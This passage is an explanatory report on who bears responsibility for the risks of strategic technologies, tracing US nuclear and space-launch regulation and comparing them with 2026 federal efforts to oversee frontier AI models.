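# Government-built and privately built strategic technologies, and who is responsible for their risks

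## What it means to build a technology and to be responsible for its risks

A strategic technology is one whose possession or failure can change a country's security or the balance of power between countries. Nuclear technology is the standard example. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is the newest. The United States handles the dangers of the two very differently. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency whose job is to keep civilian nuclear plants and materials safe, and the commission can order the reactor to shut down. A company that wants to train a frontier AI model needs no license. No federal agency has a legal duty to decide whether the model is safe, and Congress has given none the power to stop it on that ground. (The Commerce Department did force two models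 off the market in June 2026, but with a law about exports.)

Who first built a technology may explain how early the government began managing its risks. The government built the first reactors and bombs, so it was already managing the danger when companies arrived, whereas companies built frontier AI and the government has had to catch up. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on an imprecise idea of what it means for a government to build something.

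### Five roles

The phrase "government-built" runs together at least five roles:

- The funder pays for the research and the first working versions.
- The builder designs and makes the technology.
- The first buyer places the orders that carry it out of the laboratory.
- The operator runs it from day to day.
- The risk owner is the public body with a legal duty to prevent or limit the technology's harms, the powers and budget to do so, and the blame if it fails.

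Different parties can fill these roles. Taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that made the first atomic bombs, and the US Army directed it, but companies ran its plants under government contract. Buchanan and Collins (2025), two former White House officials, write in *The AI Grand Bargain* that the project would have failed without firms such as DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler. The state was the funder, only customer and risk owner, while private firms did much of the building and operating, so "yes" and "no" are both honest answers to whether the government built the bomb. For frontier AI, companies build and operate the systems, and private investors supply most of the money. Buchanan and Collins call the scaling-up of AI "essentially a private-sector activity".

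The role of risk owner needs the most care, because a body can take on the responsibility without clearly having the powers or money it requires. Neither the White House's AI task force nor the Treasury Department, for example, is a risk owner in the full sense. In October 2026 the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they had to report and fix security incidents involving their models. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, it named no penalty for companies that failed to comply, and it had not shown that it had the powers to do the job. A presidential order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI can help find, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Treasury had not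 specifically requested money for one in the 2027 budget.

### How an agency becomes responsible

A federal agency has only the powers over a private company that the law gives it, so the most solid basis for regulating a danger is a statute written for that danger. In such a statute, Congress names an agency, sets out its duties and gives it tools such as inspections, fines and orders to stop. The strongest tool is licensing, which bars an activity until the agency approves it.

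The wording of a statute matters more than it used to, because an agency that relies on a vague old law now takes a larger risk of losing in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political weight. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

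A statute can also create an office with very little power over anyone. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists among the federal AI laws, created a structure for coordinating federal work on AI and an office to run it, but no regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals before Congress in December 2026 that would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Even under the one they rate strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, most measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. An agency may therefore be unable to carry out a duty until long after Congress creates it.

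Congress usually creates a program in one law and funds it in another, normally year by year. A regulator with broad powers but only a handful of inspectors will catch few violations.

Presidents can move faster by executive order, a written instruction to the agencies, but an order can only direct powers and money that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows these limits. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Agencies must carry out the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order gives no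 one a right to enforce it in court. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense (the Department of War in executive-branch documents since September 2025) share the lead on frontier models, while the director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service found the division of technical work among them unclear.

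An order is also easy to undo. President Biden's order on AI safety, signed in October 2023, lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded it. Trump's own order was nearly abandoned before it took effect. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount how the White House called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours beforehand, after a former adviser phoned the president to object. Their account supports their conclusion that stable AI policy will have to come from Congress, at least under this administration.

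Where no suitable law exists, an agency may extend one that Congress wrote for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, a leading AI company, requiring a license before any export or transfer of two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls are laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter's legal basis at the time. Analysts at Just Security thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and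 military uses.

It is doubtful that the law stretches that far. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as having expanded it to cover the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects on more technical grounds that the export rules apply to the "release" of something controlled to a foreigner, and that the department's own export bureau had earlier held that merely potential access is not release. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

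In this episode, stretching an older law's mandate let the government act quickly and without a vote in Congress. But the law's purpose limits the questions officials can ask under it. Export law governs who abroad may have an item. It provides no test of whether a model is safe for Americans to use, and it makes no official answerable if an approved model causes harm at home.

The government can also influence a release without a formal order. On 26 June, with the controls on Anthropic still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It launched the model widely after reports in July that the administration had consented. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Cato Institute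 (2026) describes the process in nearly the same way, comparing it to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration, and complains that no one knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Since a progressive and a libertarian think tank agree on the facts to this extent, the description is probably fair. If so, officials in Washington can in practice delay a frontier model, but there is still no public standard and no agency that must answer for the result.

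### Regulating, promoting, buying and coordinating

An agency can be deeply involved with a technology without being responsible for any of its risks, so the kind of involvement matters. Regulating means setting binding rules for others and punishing those who break them. Promoting means helping an industry grow through grants, research, permits or diplomacy. An agency that has to do both always has a reason to play down any danger that would slow the industry.

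A government that buys a technology can influence it through the terms of the contract. Its influence depends on its share of the seller's revenue. If it is the only buyer, or nearly so, it can set terms that the company would refuse from a minor customer. Even then, the terms cover only what the government buys, and the company may sell something quite different to everyone else.

Coordinating means bringing agencies or companies together to share information and agree on plans. It works as long as everyone wants to take part. In early December 2026, the Super Intelligence Force got six companies to promise to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

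These differences lie behind a dispute inside the government over which agency should test AI models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Commerce officials objected to housing the work in the intelligence agencies, arguing that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would distrust the tests. An agency needs to argue this way only if it can't compel companies to cooperate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect a reactor without relying on the operator's goodwill.

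### The hypothesis and its rivals

The obvious explanation can now be stated as a claim that can be tested against cases. When the state builds or buys a technology first, an agency becomes responsible for both the technology and its risks. When firms build it first, Congress has to assign responsibility for the risks later, and several agencies usually end up sharing it.

The first half is plausible because a government-built technology has an office looking after it before any private owner appears. That office has a budget, a staff, and officials whose careers suffer if something goes wrong. Letting companies in then takes a new law, and Congress can attach conditions before any company has a business to defend. A privately built technology, by contrast, has customers, investors and lobbyists before most officials understand it, and each existing agency takes on whichever harm is closest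 to the work it already does.

The division of technologies into public and private is open to dispute. Buchanan and Collins count nuclear power, space travel, personal computing and the internet among the technologies that came directly from government efforts or from significant public funding, and they trace some of AI's roots to government-funded science as well. Genetic engineering began in university laboratories that relied largely on federal grants. Companies then built most of the internet that people use and most biotechnology products. Nearly every strategic technology looks public when classified by who funded it, but even parts of the atomic bomb program look private when classified by who built them.

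For this reason the hypothesis covers building and buying but not funding. A research grant leaves the state with a published paper and no asset to look after. Excluding funding may be a mistake, and the internet and genetic engineering are useful test cases because both began with public money.

Factors other than who built a technology might explain how strictly the state controls it. Buchanan and Collins observe that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use, whereas AI attracted paying customers and private capital early. If so, the lack of a market might explain both why the state built the earlier technologies and why no industry resisted strict control, and the state's role as builder would not itself be the cause of that control. Control points might also matter. These are scarce inputs, sites or steps, such as enriched uranium or a rocket launch range, at which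 the state can require permission. Regardless of who built it, a technology with a good control point may be easy to license, while software that anyone can copy may be hard to license.

Grogan (2026) holds in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that every dual-use technology that has changed the calculus of state power has come under government authority because of its nature. On this view, who builds the technology affects at most how long this takes. A single exception would refute the claim. "Government authority" is also vague, because an army can secure its own supply of a technology without doing anything to protect the public from it.

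### The questions for each case

This report applies the same questions to nine technologies: nuclear weapons and power, space launch, early computers and microchips, the internet, strong cryptography, biotechnology, consumer drones, social media and frontier AI.

- Who filled the five roles, and did any of them change hands?
- What control point existed, if any?
- What event prompted the government to act?
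- How many years passed between the technology's first use outside the laboratory and the day an agency gained binding power over its dangers?
- Who pays for harm: the company, its insurers, the victims, or taxpayers through an indemnity, which is a government promise to pay damages above a set amount in the company's place?

A technology that the state built and then left without a risk owner would count against the hypothesis. So would a private technology for which Congress promptly named one agency with the power to stop it. Nine cases are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, because lawmakers who face a new danger tend to borrow from their response to the last one.

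All nine cases are American, as are the leading frontier AI companies. Keeping to one country also means that every case involves the same Congress, courts and constitution, though all three have changed over eighty years. However, the cases reveal little about what other governments would do. The European Union's AI Act gives European regulators statutory authority over AI systems, as The Next Web points out, although American firms built most of the leading models. European cases might make the builder look less important.

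## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: from state monopoly to licensed industry

Nuclear technology should be the clearest test of whether responsibility for a technology's risks depends on who built it, because no private nuclear industry existed when Congress wrote the first nuclear law. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to own nearly everything in the field.

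### The monopoly of 1946

Under section 5, the AEC owned all fissionable material in the country, which meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else it judged capable of releasing large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. A hospital or company could hold some with permission but could not own it, and the AEC could never give an applicant enough for a bomb. The AEC also had to take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. The rules for uranium and thorium ore were looser. Private firms could mine the ore, but they needed a license to sell or ship it afterward.

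Section 4 applied the same principle to plants, making the AEC the sole owner of every facility that could produce fissionable material, except research equipment too small to yield a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. Section 7 let the AEC license civilian uses of atomic energy, but it first had to send Congress, through the president, a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and then wait 90 days while Congress was in session. The delay gave lawmakers time to write new rules before the AEC issued the first license.

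Section 10 made "restricted data" secret from the moment someone produced it, whereas ordinarily a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The term meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except whatever the AEC decided was safe to publish. The definition had no exception for scientists who worked without government money. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

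Section 11 barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons and revoked existing ones, with compensation for the owners. Inventors could still patent civilian uses, but the AEC could make them license an important invention to others for a reasonable royalty. Because companies could not own the fuel, the plants or the central inventions, they had little reason to invest their own money in the field.

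The act gave control of all this to five full-time commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They took over the Army's bombs, factories and contracts. The armed forces kept some influence through a liaison committee, whose objections could reach the president. The AEC could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that the military had custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile from the Eisenhower administration onward, although it still could not use one without the president's authority.

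The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a risk owner in the full sense from the start. It could set binding standards to protect health and prevent explosions, it had inspectors and money, and a joint committee of 18 members of Congress oversaw it. Congress created the AEC only a year after the bomb was first used, and it took over from the Army.

Private firms had sold radium for cancer treatment and luminous paint since the early 1900s. Reactors also produced radioactive materials that hospitals wanted, and the 1946 act let the AEC withhold these from any user who fell short of its health standards. The act's definition of such materials left out radium, and Congress gave federal nuclear regulators power over it only in 2005. Neither radium nor the reactor products that hospitals used could make a bomb, so the difference is explained by the state's ownership of the reactors, not the danger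 of an explosion. But the reactors were also the only source of their products, so we can't tell from this comparison whether building the reactors or controlling the supply mattered more.

### Private firms in state-owned plants

Companies did much of the work under the state monopoly. The 1946 act let the AEC hire contractors to run its plants if they submitted to frequent inspection, obeyed its safety rules and asked permission before subcontracting. The arrangement dated from the war. Union Carbide ran the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until 1984. DuPont built the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State and ran it until General Electric took over in 1946.

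DuPont built the Hanford works for its costs plus one dollar. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the company was still sensitive about charges that it had profiteered in the First World War, so it promised to leave bomb work afterwards and offered its patents to the government. But it returned within a few years. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont would build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms as the $350 million Hanford works, with the government paying all costs and a second one-dollar fee.

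DuPont was more concerned about liability. The planners were thinking of women who had painted watch dials with radium around the time of the First World War and fallen ill years later, according to *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*. This passage on the blog Isegoria appears to come from the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who led the bomb project. It also recounts that the United States took on all responsibility for the "unusual hazards" of DuPont's work, and that President Roosevelt initialed his approval. Taxpayers thus carried the contractor's nuclear risk years before Congress considered the question. The 1946 act compensated owners whose property the state took but made no provision for neighbors whom a plant might injure.

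Under the rules in *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the Safety Act*, the Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons plants, still indemnifies contractors at its nuclear sites against nuclear liability and charges them no fee. In its *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), the department asked lawmakers not to reduce this coverage, arguing that it protects the public at low cost and has no adequate substitute. The department has its own interest in keeping the coverage, since firms would presumably demand higher fees or turn down the work if they had to bear the risk themselves.

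### Licenses for private reactors

By the early 1950s the monopoly had produced a large arsenal but no commercial electricity. The Soviet Union had its own bomb, Britain was building a power station, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The following August, Congress replaced the 1946 act with the Atomic Energy Act, *Public Law 703* (1954).

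Under the new act, a company could own a reactor if it had a license from the AEC. The company needed a permit to build the plant and, once the plant was ready, a license to operate it. The AEC could change or revoke the license, and opponents could ask for a hearing and challenge the decision in court. The act also opened much of the secret technical data to industry.

Congress let private companies operate reactors before it let them own the fuel. The first utilities had to lease fuel from the government, and private ownership became legal only in 1964. The government also ran uranium enrichment until it sold its enrichment corporation in 1998. For decades, the government therefore had much more power over utilities than a regulator usually has, because it could revoke their licenses if they broke the rules and they needed its services to obtain fuel.

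The United States required licenses for nuclear power plants before it had a nuclear power industry. The first full-scale American plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a reactor that the AEC still owned. The first large plant built entirely with private money, Dresden in Illinois, followed in 1960. No utility had ever run a power reactor without permission, so licensing did not take away a freedom that utilities already had.

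### Who would pay for an accident

Being able to get a license was not enough to persuade companies to build reactors, because no one could say how much a serious accident would cost. In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study that estimated the damage from a worst-case accident. In its scenario, a reactor about 30 miles from a large city released half of its radioactive fission products into the air. The upper estimate was about 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC stressed that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but private insurers had almost no experience to judge the odds by. By pooling their resources they could offer $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the study's upper estimate for property damage.

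The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. It required the owner of a large reactor to buy the $60 million of private insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the federal government, and limited everyone's combined liability for an accident to the total, $560 million. The worst case in WASH-740 shows how this divided the risk:

- Insurers would have paid $60 million, or 0.9% of the $7 billion.
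- Taxpayers would have paid $500 million, or 7.1%.
- The victims would have borne the remaining $6.44 billion, or 92%, unless Congress voted them more.

The company that owned the reactor would have lost its plant but owed the public nothing beyond its insurance. The public therefore carried nearly all of the extreme risk. Most of it fell on people who lived near the reactor, and a small part fell on taxpayers.

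Supporters of the law reasonably answered that an ordinary utility facing claims of $7 billion would have gone bankrupt, so unlimited liability would have been worth little to the victims, whereas the act guaranteed them a fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that the cap helped encourage private investment. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978 and accepted a lower court's finding that the reactors at issue would probably not have gone ahead without it. That finding suggests both that the act worked and that private investors would not accept the full risk of the technology at any price they could charge for electricity.

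Since 1975, Congress has required reactor owners to contribute to a shared fund after an accident at any owner's plant. By 1982, this fund had replaced the federal indemnity for large reactors.

| | 1957 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | $500 million from the federal government | About $15.6 billion from all reactor owners |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | About $16.1 billion |
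| Damage above the limit | Victims, unless Congress acted | Victims, unless Congress acts |

The present total comes from the American Nuclear Society, and the private share rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. After a major accident, owners would owe about $166 million for each of the 94 reactors in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly maximum of $24.7 million per reactor, so the whole industry would contribute about $2.3 billion a year and victims might wait nearly seven years for all the money. Congress would have to approve payment for damage above the limit, and the act names no source of funds.

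No accident has yet required more than the first layer of coverage. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. But the $7 billion damage estimate in WASH-740 would be roughly $80 billion in today's money, and the current fund would cover only about a fifth of that. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065. It had earlier adapted the idea of an indemnity to cover rocket launches.

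### Whether ownership made the technology safe

The AEC had unusually strong powers over its own plants, but it also had to deliver a weapons program. Between 1951 and 1962 it set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada, while assuring people downwind that the fallout posed no danger. When ranchers and families with cancer sued, an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the government was immune, because the law that lets citizens sue it for negligence excludes policy decisions. A private company that did the same would not have had this immunity. Congress set up a compensation program in 1990.

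Hanford had worse lasting effects. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine for a military monitoring experiment, roughly 500 times as much as later escaped from Three Mile Island. The public learned of it only in 1986. The site still has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, many of which have leaked, and the Energy Department expects the cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Local residents sued the contractors, including DuPont and General Electric, which argued that they had only followed government instructions. A federal appeals court rejected that defense in 2008, but the government paid for the companies under the old indemnities.

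This record is due partly to secrecy and more to the urgency of the arms race. Still, no outside body could inspect the weapons plants or order them to stop work, because the agency responsible for the danger was also creating it. State ownership quickly made an agency responsible for the technology's risks, but that agency answered only to a few officials and lawmakers with security clearances, most of whom wanted to build more weapons.

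The same conflict affected civilian power, because the 1954 act required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* describes the aim as protecting the public without imposing excessive requirements that would slow the industry's growth. In 1956 a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned the AEC that there was not enough evidence to be sure that a novel reactor planned near Detroit could run safely there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the panel's letter. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on license applications. The Detroit reactor, Fermi 1, partially melted down in 1966 but released no dangerous radiation beyond the site.

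A court forced a larger change. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its major decisions. The AEC read this narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental harm unless someone raised it, and they accepted other agencies' word on matters such as water quality. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's reading made "a mockery" of the law and that the agency had to weigh environmental effects itself at every stage. Around the same time, AEC researchers testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems their agency was approving.

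In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Its functions went to separate regulatory and research bodies, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspecting civilian plants in January 1975. A research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over the laboratories, reactor development and the weapons plants. The United States had a nuclear safety agency about a year after the first bomb test, but it took more than 28 more years to create one with no duty to promote the technology. The split covered only the civilian side. The Energy Department still largely regulates the safety of its own weapons sites, and the outside board that Congress created for them in 1988 can recommend changes but cannot order them.

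The NRC's independence did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island four years later. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments shut off much of the emergency cooling water. The accident caused no immediate deaths and released little radiation, but the presidential commission that investigated it concluded that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, could not ensure acceptable safety. The NRC's staff had concentrated on equipment design and paid too little attention to the people running the equipment. Afterwards the NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and tested emergency plans, and it stationed more inspectors at plants. The utilities founded an institute to inspect one another. They had a financial reason to do so, because their shared insurance fund could charge every owner for an accident at any one plant.

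### Faster licensing and the regulator's independence

The NRC is now rewriting most of its rules, under pressure from Congress and the president. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to license reactors efficiently, in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In May 2025 President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months, caps on the fees the NRC can recover, a smaller safety committee and a complete revision of the regulations.

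The case for faster licensing starts with how few reactors the country has built since the 1970s. According to the order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that owners later completed, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it collects more money when a review is slow. The order also argues that the NRC tries to remove remote risks without counting the harm from other sources of power. This argument has force because pollution from coal plants kills people in normal operation, and an agency that looks only at reactors will never count those deaths. The construction figures are weaker evidence. Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and cost overruns also led utilities to stop ordering reactors, and the two completed reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, ran years late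 after the NRC had licensed them.

The NRC has moved quickly. Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* reported in May 2026 that the agency had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. It had also finished a new licensing framework for reactors of any type 21 months before Congress's deadline, and was working on 33 sets of rules, compared with three to six in a normal year. The chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that the staff were rushing but conceded that some rules would miss the order's 18-month target of November.

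The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. The NRC has long assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, so it has required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit. In July 2026 it proposed to drop that requirement and rely on fixed limits. *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* (Rowe, 2026) quotes the NRC as saying that the change would still provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection* (2026), the physicist Frank von Hippel warns of lasting consequences for public safety and says that the administration's distrust of regulation is giving visibility to a fringe theory that low doses are good for health. The NRC could defend fixed limits without that theory. But Trump's order goes too far in saying that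 the no-threshold model lacks a sound scientific basis, since the National Academies found in 2006 that it fitted the evidence best.

Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats on the spending committees, are worried about the combined effect of 27 sets of rule changes. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted in September, they say they support efficient regulation but ask whether the NRC has assessed that effect. They also request any written dissents by NRC staff and ask what evidence would lead the agency to restore a rule it had removed. These requests are a practical test of the NRC's independence, because an agency that is free to follow the evidence should be able to say what would change its decisions.

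The White House has also gained more direct influence over the NRC. Its budget office now reviews the agency's rules before they take effect. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. Hanson said the president gave no cause, although the law still lists the same three grounds for removal as the 1946 act. In Acharya (2026), *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, Nieh responds to such concerns by arguing that a regulator can stay independent without being cut off from the country's needs, and that rising demand for power requires faster decisions.

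The safety committee that Congress protected in 1957 is losing part of its work. In July 2026, Democrats objected to a bill that would limit its reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). In November, the NRC announced a similar change by regulation, under which the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs and other matters important to safety (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*). The committee's chairman welcomed the rule. Experts gain little from reviewing the same design many times, but the risk depends on who decides which designs are familiar enough to skip.

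Some new reactors do not need an NRC license. Another May 2025 order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), puts advanced test reactors under the Energy Department if the department has enough control over them and they sell no electricity. A 1974 law gives the NRC authority over reactors that demonstrate suitability for commercial use, so the order declares that the test reactors are for research. That is a generous reading, since Aalo Atomics, one of the companies involved, said that its test had validated its fueling and control systems "at commercial scale" and plans to sell reactors to power AI data centers.

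The order set a goal of three working test reactors by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) explains that Aalo's reactor did so in a zero-power test, which checks the physics of the core but reveals little about how a reactor behaves when hot, which is when most serious accidents happen. The armed forces have their own route. A third order, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), requires the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base within three years.

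These projects can then help a company win a commercial license. Trump's order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to look only at risks that the Energy or Defense Department had not already addressed. The final rule is more cautious, and the NRC will still evaluate each commercial project independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* says that an applicant may cite an earlier authorization as evidence that a design is safe, but must show how the design meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in design, site or hazards.

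Even so, the NRC will rely on evidence from the Energy Department, which has a stake in the result. For each test reactor, the order requires the energy secretary to appoint a team that helps the applicant through the process and reports directly to the secretary. The secretary also had to meet the July deadline. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 to separate promoting reactors from regulating them, but the Energy Department now does both for test reactors.

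## Space launch: licensing private rockets after the state monopoly

The US government also controlled rockets from the start, and its monopoly on launching them outlasted its monopoly on reactors by almost three decades. Yet when a company launched its own rocket in 1982, no agency was responsible for deciding whether the flight was safe. President Reagan gave the Transportation Department that responsibility in 1984, largely because the department had a record of deregulation.

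### Rockets as a state activity

The first American space rockets were missiles that carried satellites or capsules instead of warheads. In January 1958 the Army launched Explorer 1, the first US satellite, on a rocket derived from its Redstone missile. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, later that year. In 1962 NASA put John Glenn into orbit on an Atlas, which the Air Force had developed to carry nuclear warheads.

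Companies did much of the building, as they had with the bomb. General Dynamics made the Atlas, Martin Marietta the Titan and McDonnell Douglas the Delta. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, manufacturers built such rockets only under contract to NASA or the Department of Defense between 1963 and 1982. A firm that wanted a communications satellite in orbit had to hire NASA, which bought the rocket and supervised the contractor that launched it.

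The government also managed the danger through the Air Force and NASA, which controlled the main launch ranges. A safety officer there could destroy a rocket that strayed off course. But this power came from running the site, so it did not cover rockets launched from private land.

In the late 1970s the government decided to stop buying nearly all expendable rockets, which fly only once, and to launch its satellites on the reusable Space Shuttle. It soon became clear that the Shuttle could not fly often enough to meet demand. The rocket manufacturers, who were about to lose their only customer, began considering selling launches themselves. Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, was already competing with NASA for commercial satellites.

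### A launch with no agency in charge

Space Services Inc., a small Texas company, launched its Conestoga rocket on 9 September 1982 from a cattle company's land on Matagorda Island, off the Texas coast. *The Launch of Conestoga I* (Hannah, 1982), written by the company's founder, reports that 31 technicians took part and that the 37-foot rocket climbed 195 miles and traveled 321 miles downrange. This was a test flight, and the rocket did not reach orbit.

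Getting permission was slow. The FAA says the company had to deal with 18 agencies and 22 federal statutes. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Background for 16 November 1983 Cabinet Council on Commerce and Trade Meeting* (1983), a set of cabinet papers that the CIA later released, lists only three formal approvals: an arms export license from the State Department, a radio license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and an FAA exemption for the use of airspace. Both counts can be right, because a company may have to follow an agency's rules without needing its permission to launch.

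The State Department treated the launch as an export because rockets were on its list of munitions and this one was leaving the country. Forty-four years later, the Commerce Department stretched export law in a similar way to restrict Anthropic's models. The State Department consulted other agencies about the rocket's safety and could require insurance to compensate foreign governments. But it could refuse a license only to protect world peace, foreign policy or national security, or because the applicant had broken the export rules. The danger of a rocket falling on a Texas town did not clearly fall under any of these grounds. The FAA's rules addressed that danger more directly. They prohibited collision hazards and, without an exemption, flights within 1,500 feet of uninvolved people or property. But they were airspace rules, and no one had written a safety standard for a private launch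 site.

Private launches are a problem for the idea that a state-built technology comes with someone responsible for its risks. After more than two decades of launching rockets, the government had experienced safety officers and detailed procedures, but they covered only its own launch ranges, and someone still had to extend that responsibility to private launches.

### Choosing the Transportation Department

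In May 1983 Reagan set up a working group, led by the State Department and NASA, to recommend a lead agency. The group first favored NASA, which had the most relevant expertise of any civilian agency. NASA declined because the role might conflict with running the Shuttle. It sold Shuttle launches, so it would have been overseeing its competitors. NASA also opposed giving the lead agency access to other agencies' internal information, partly to protect its own bids for launch contracts.

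The group wanted a civilian agency, and it preferred a department-level office without regulatory duties so that no regulator would oversee its own work. That left the Commerce and Transportation Departments, which competed largely on how little they would regulate. Commerce said it was the least likely to develop an "overregulation mentality". Transportation cited its part in deregulating airlines, trucking and railroads. It also argued that a parent department could defend the FAA when "complaining interests (e.g., safety, environment)" objected to its cutting procedures.

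At a cabinet meeting on 16 November 1983, Reagan chose the Department of Transportation as the lead agency for private launches. He signed Executive Order 12465 on 24 February 1984, giving the department the job of "encouraging and facilitating" them (Reagan Library 1984). The Commercial Space Launch Act of 30 October 1984 required a license for private launches and let the department refuse one to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The act also required the department to promote the industry. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission ten years earlier because it both regulated and promoted the nuclear industry.

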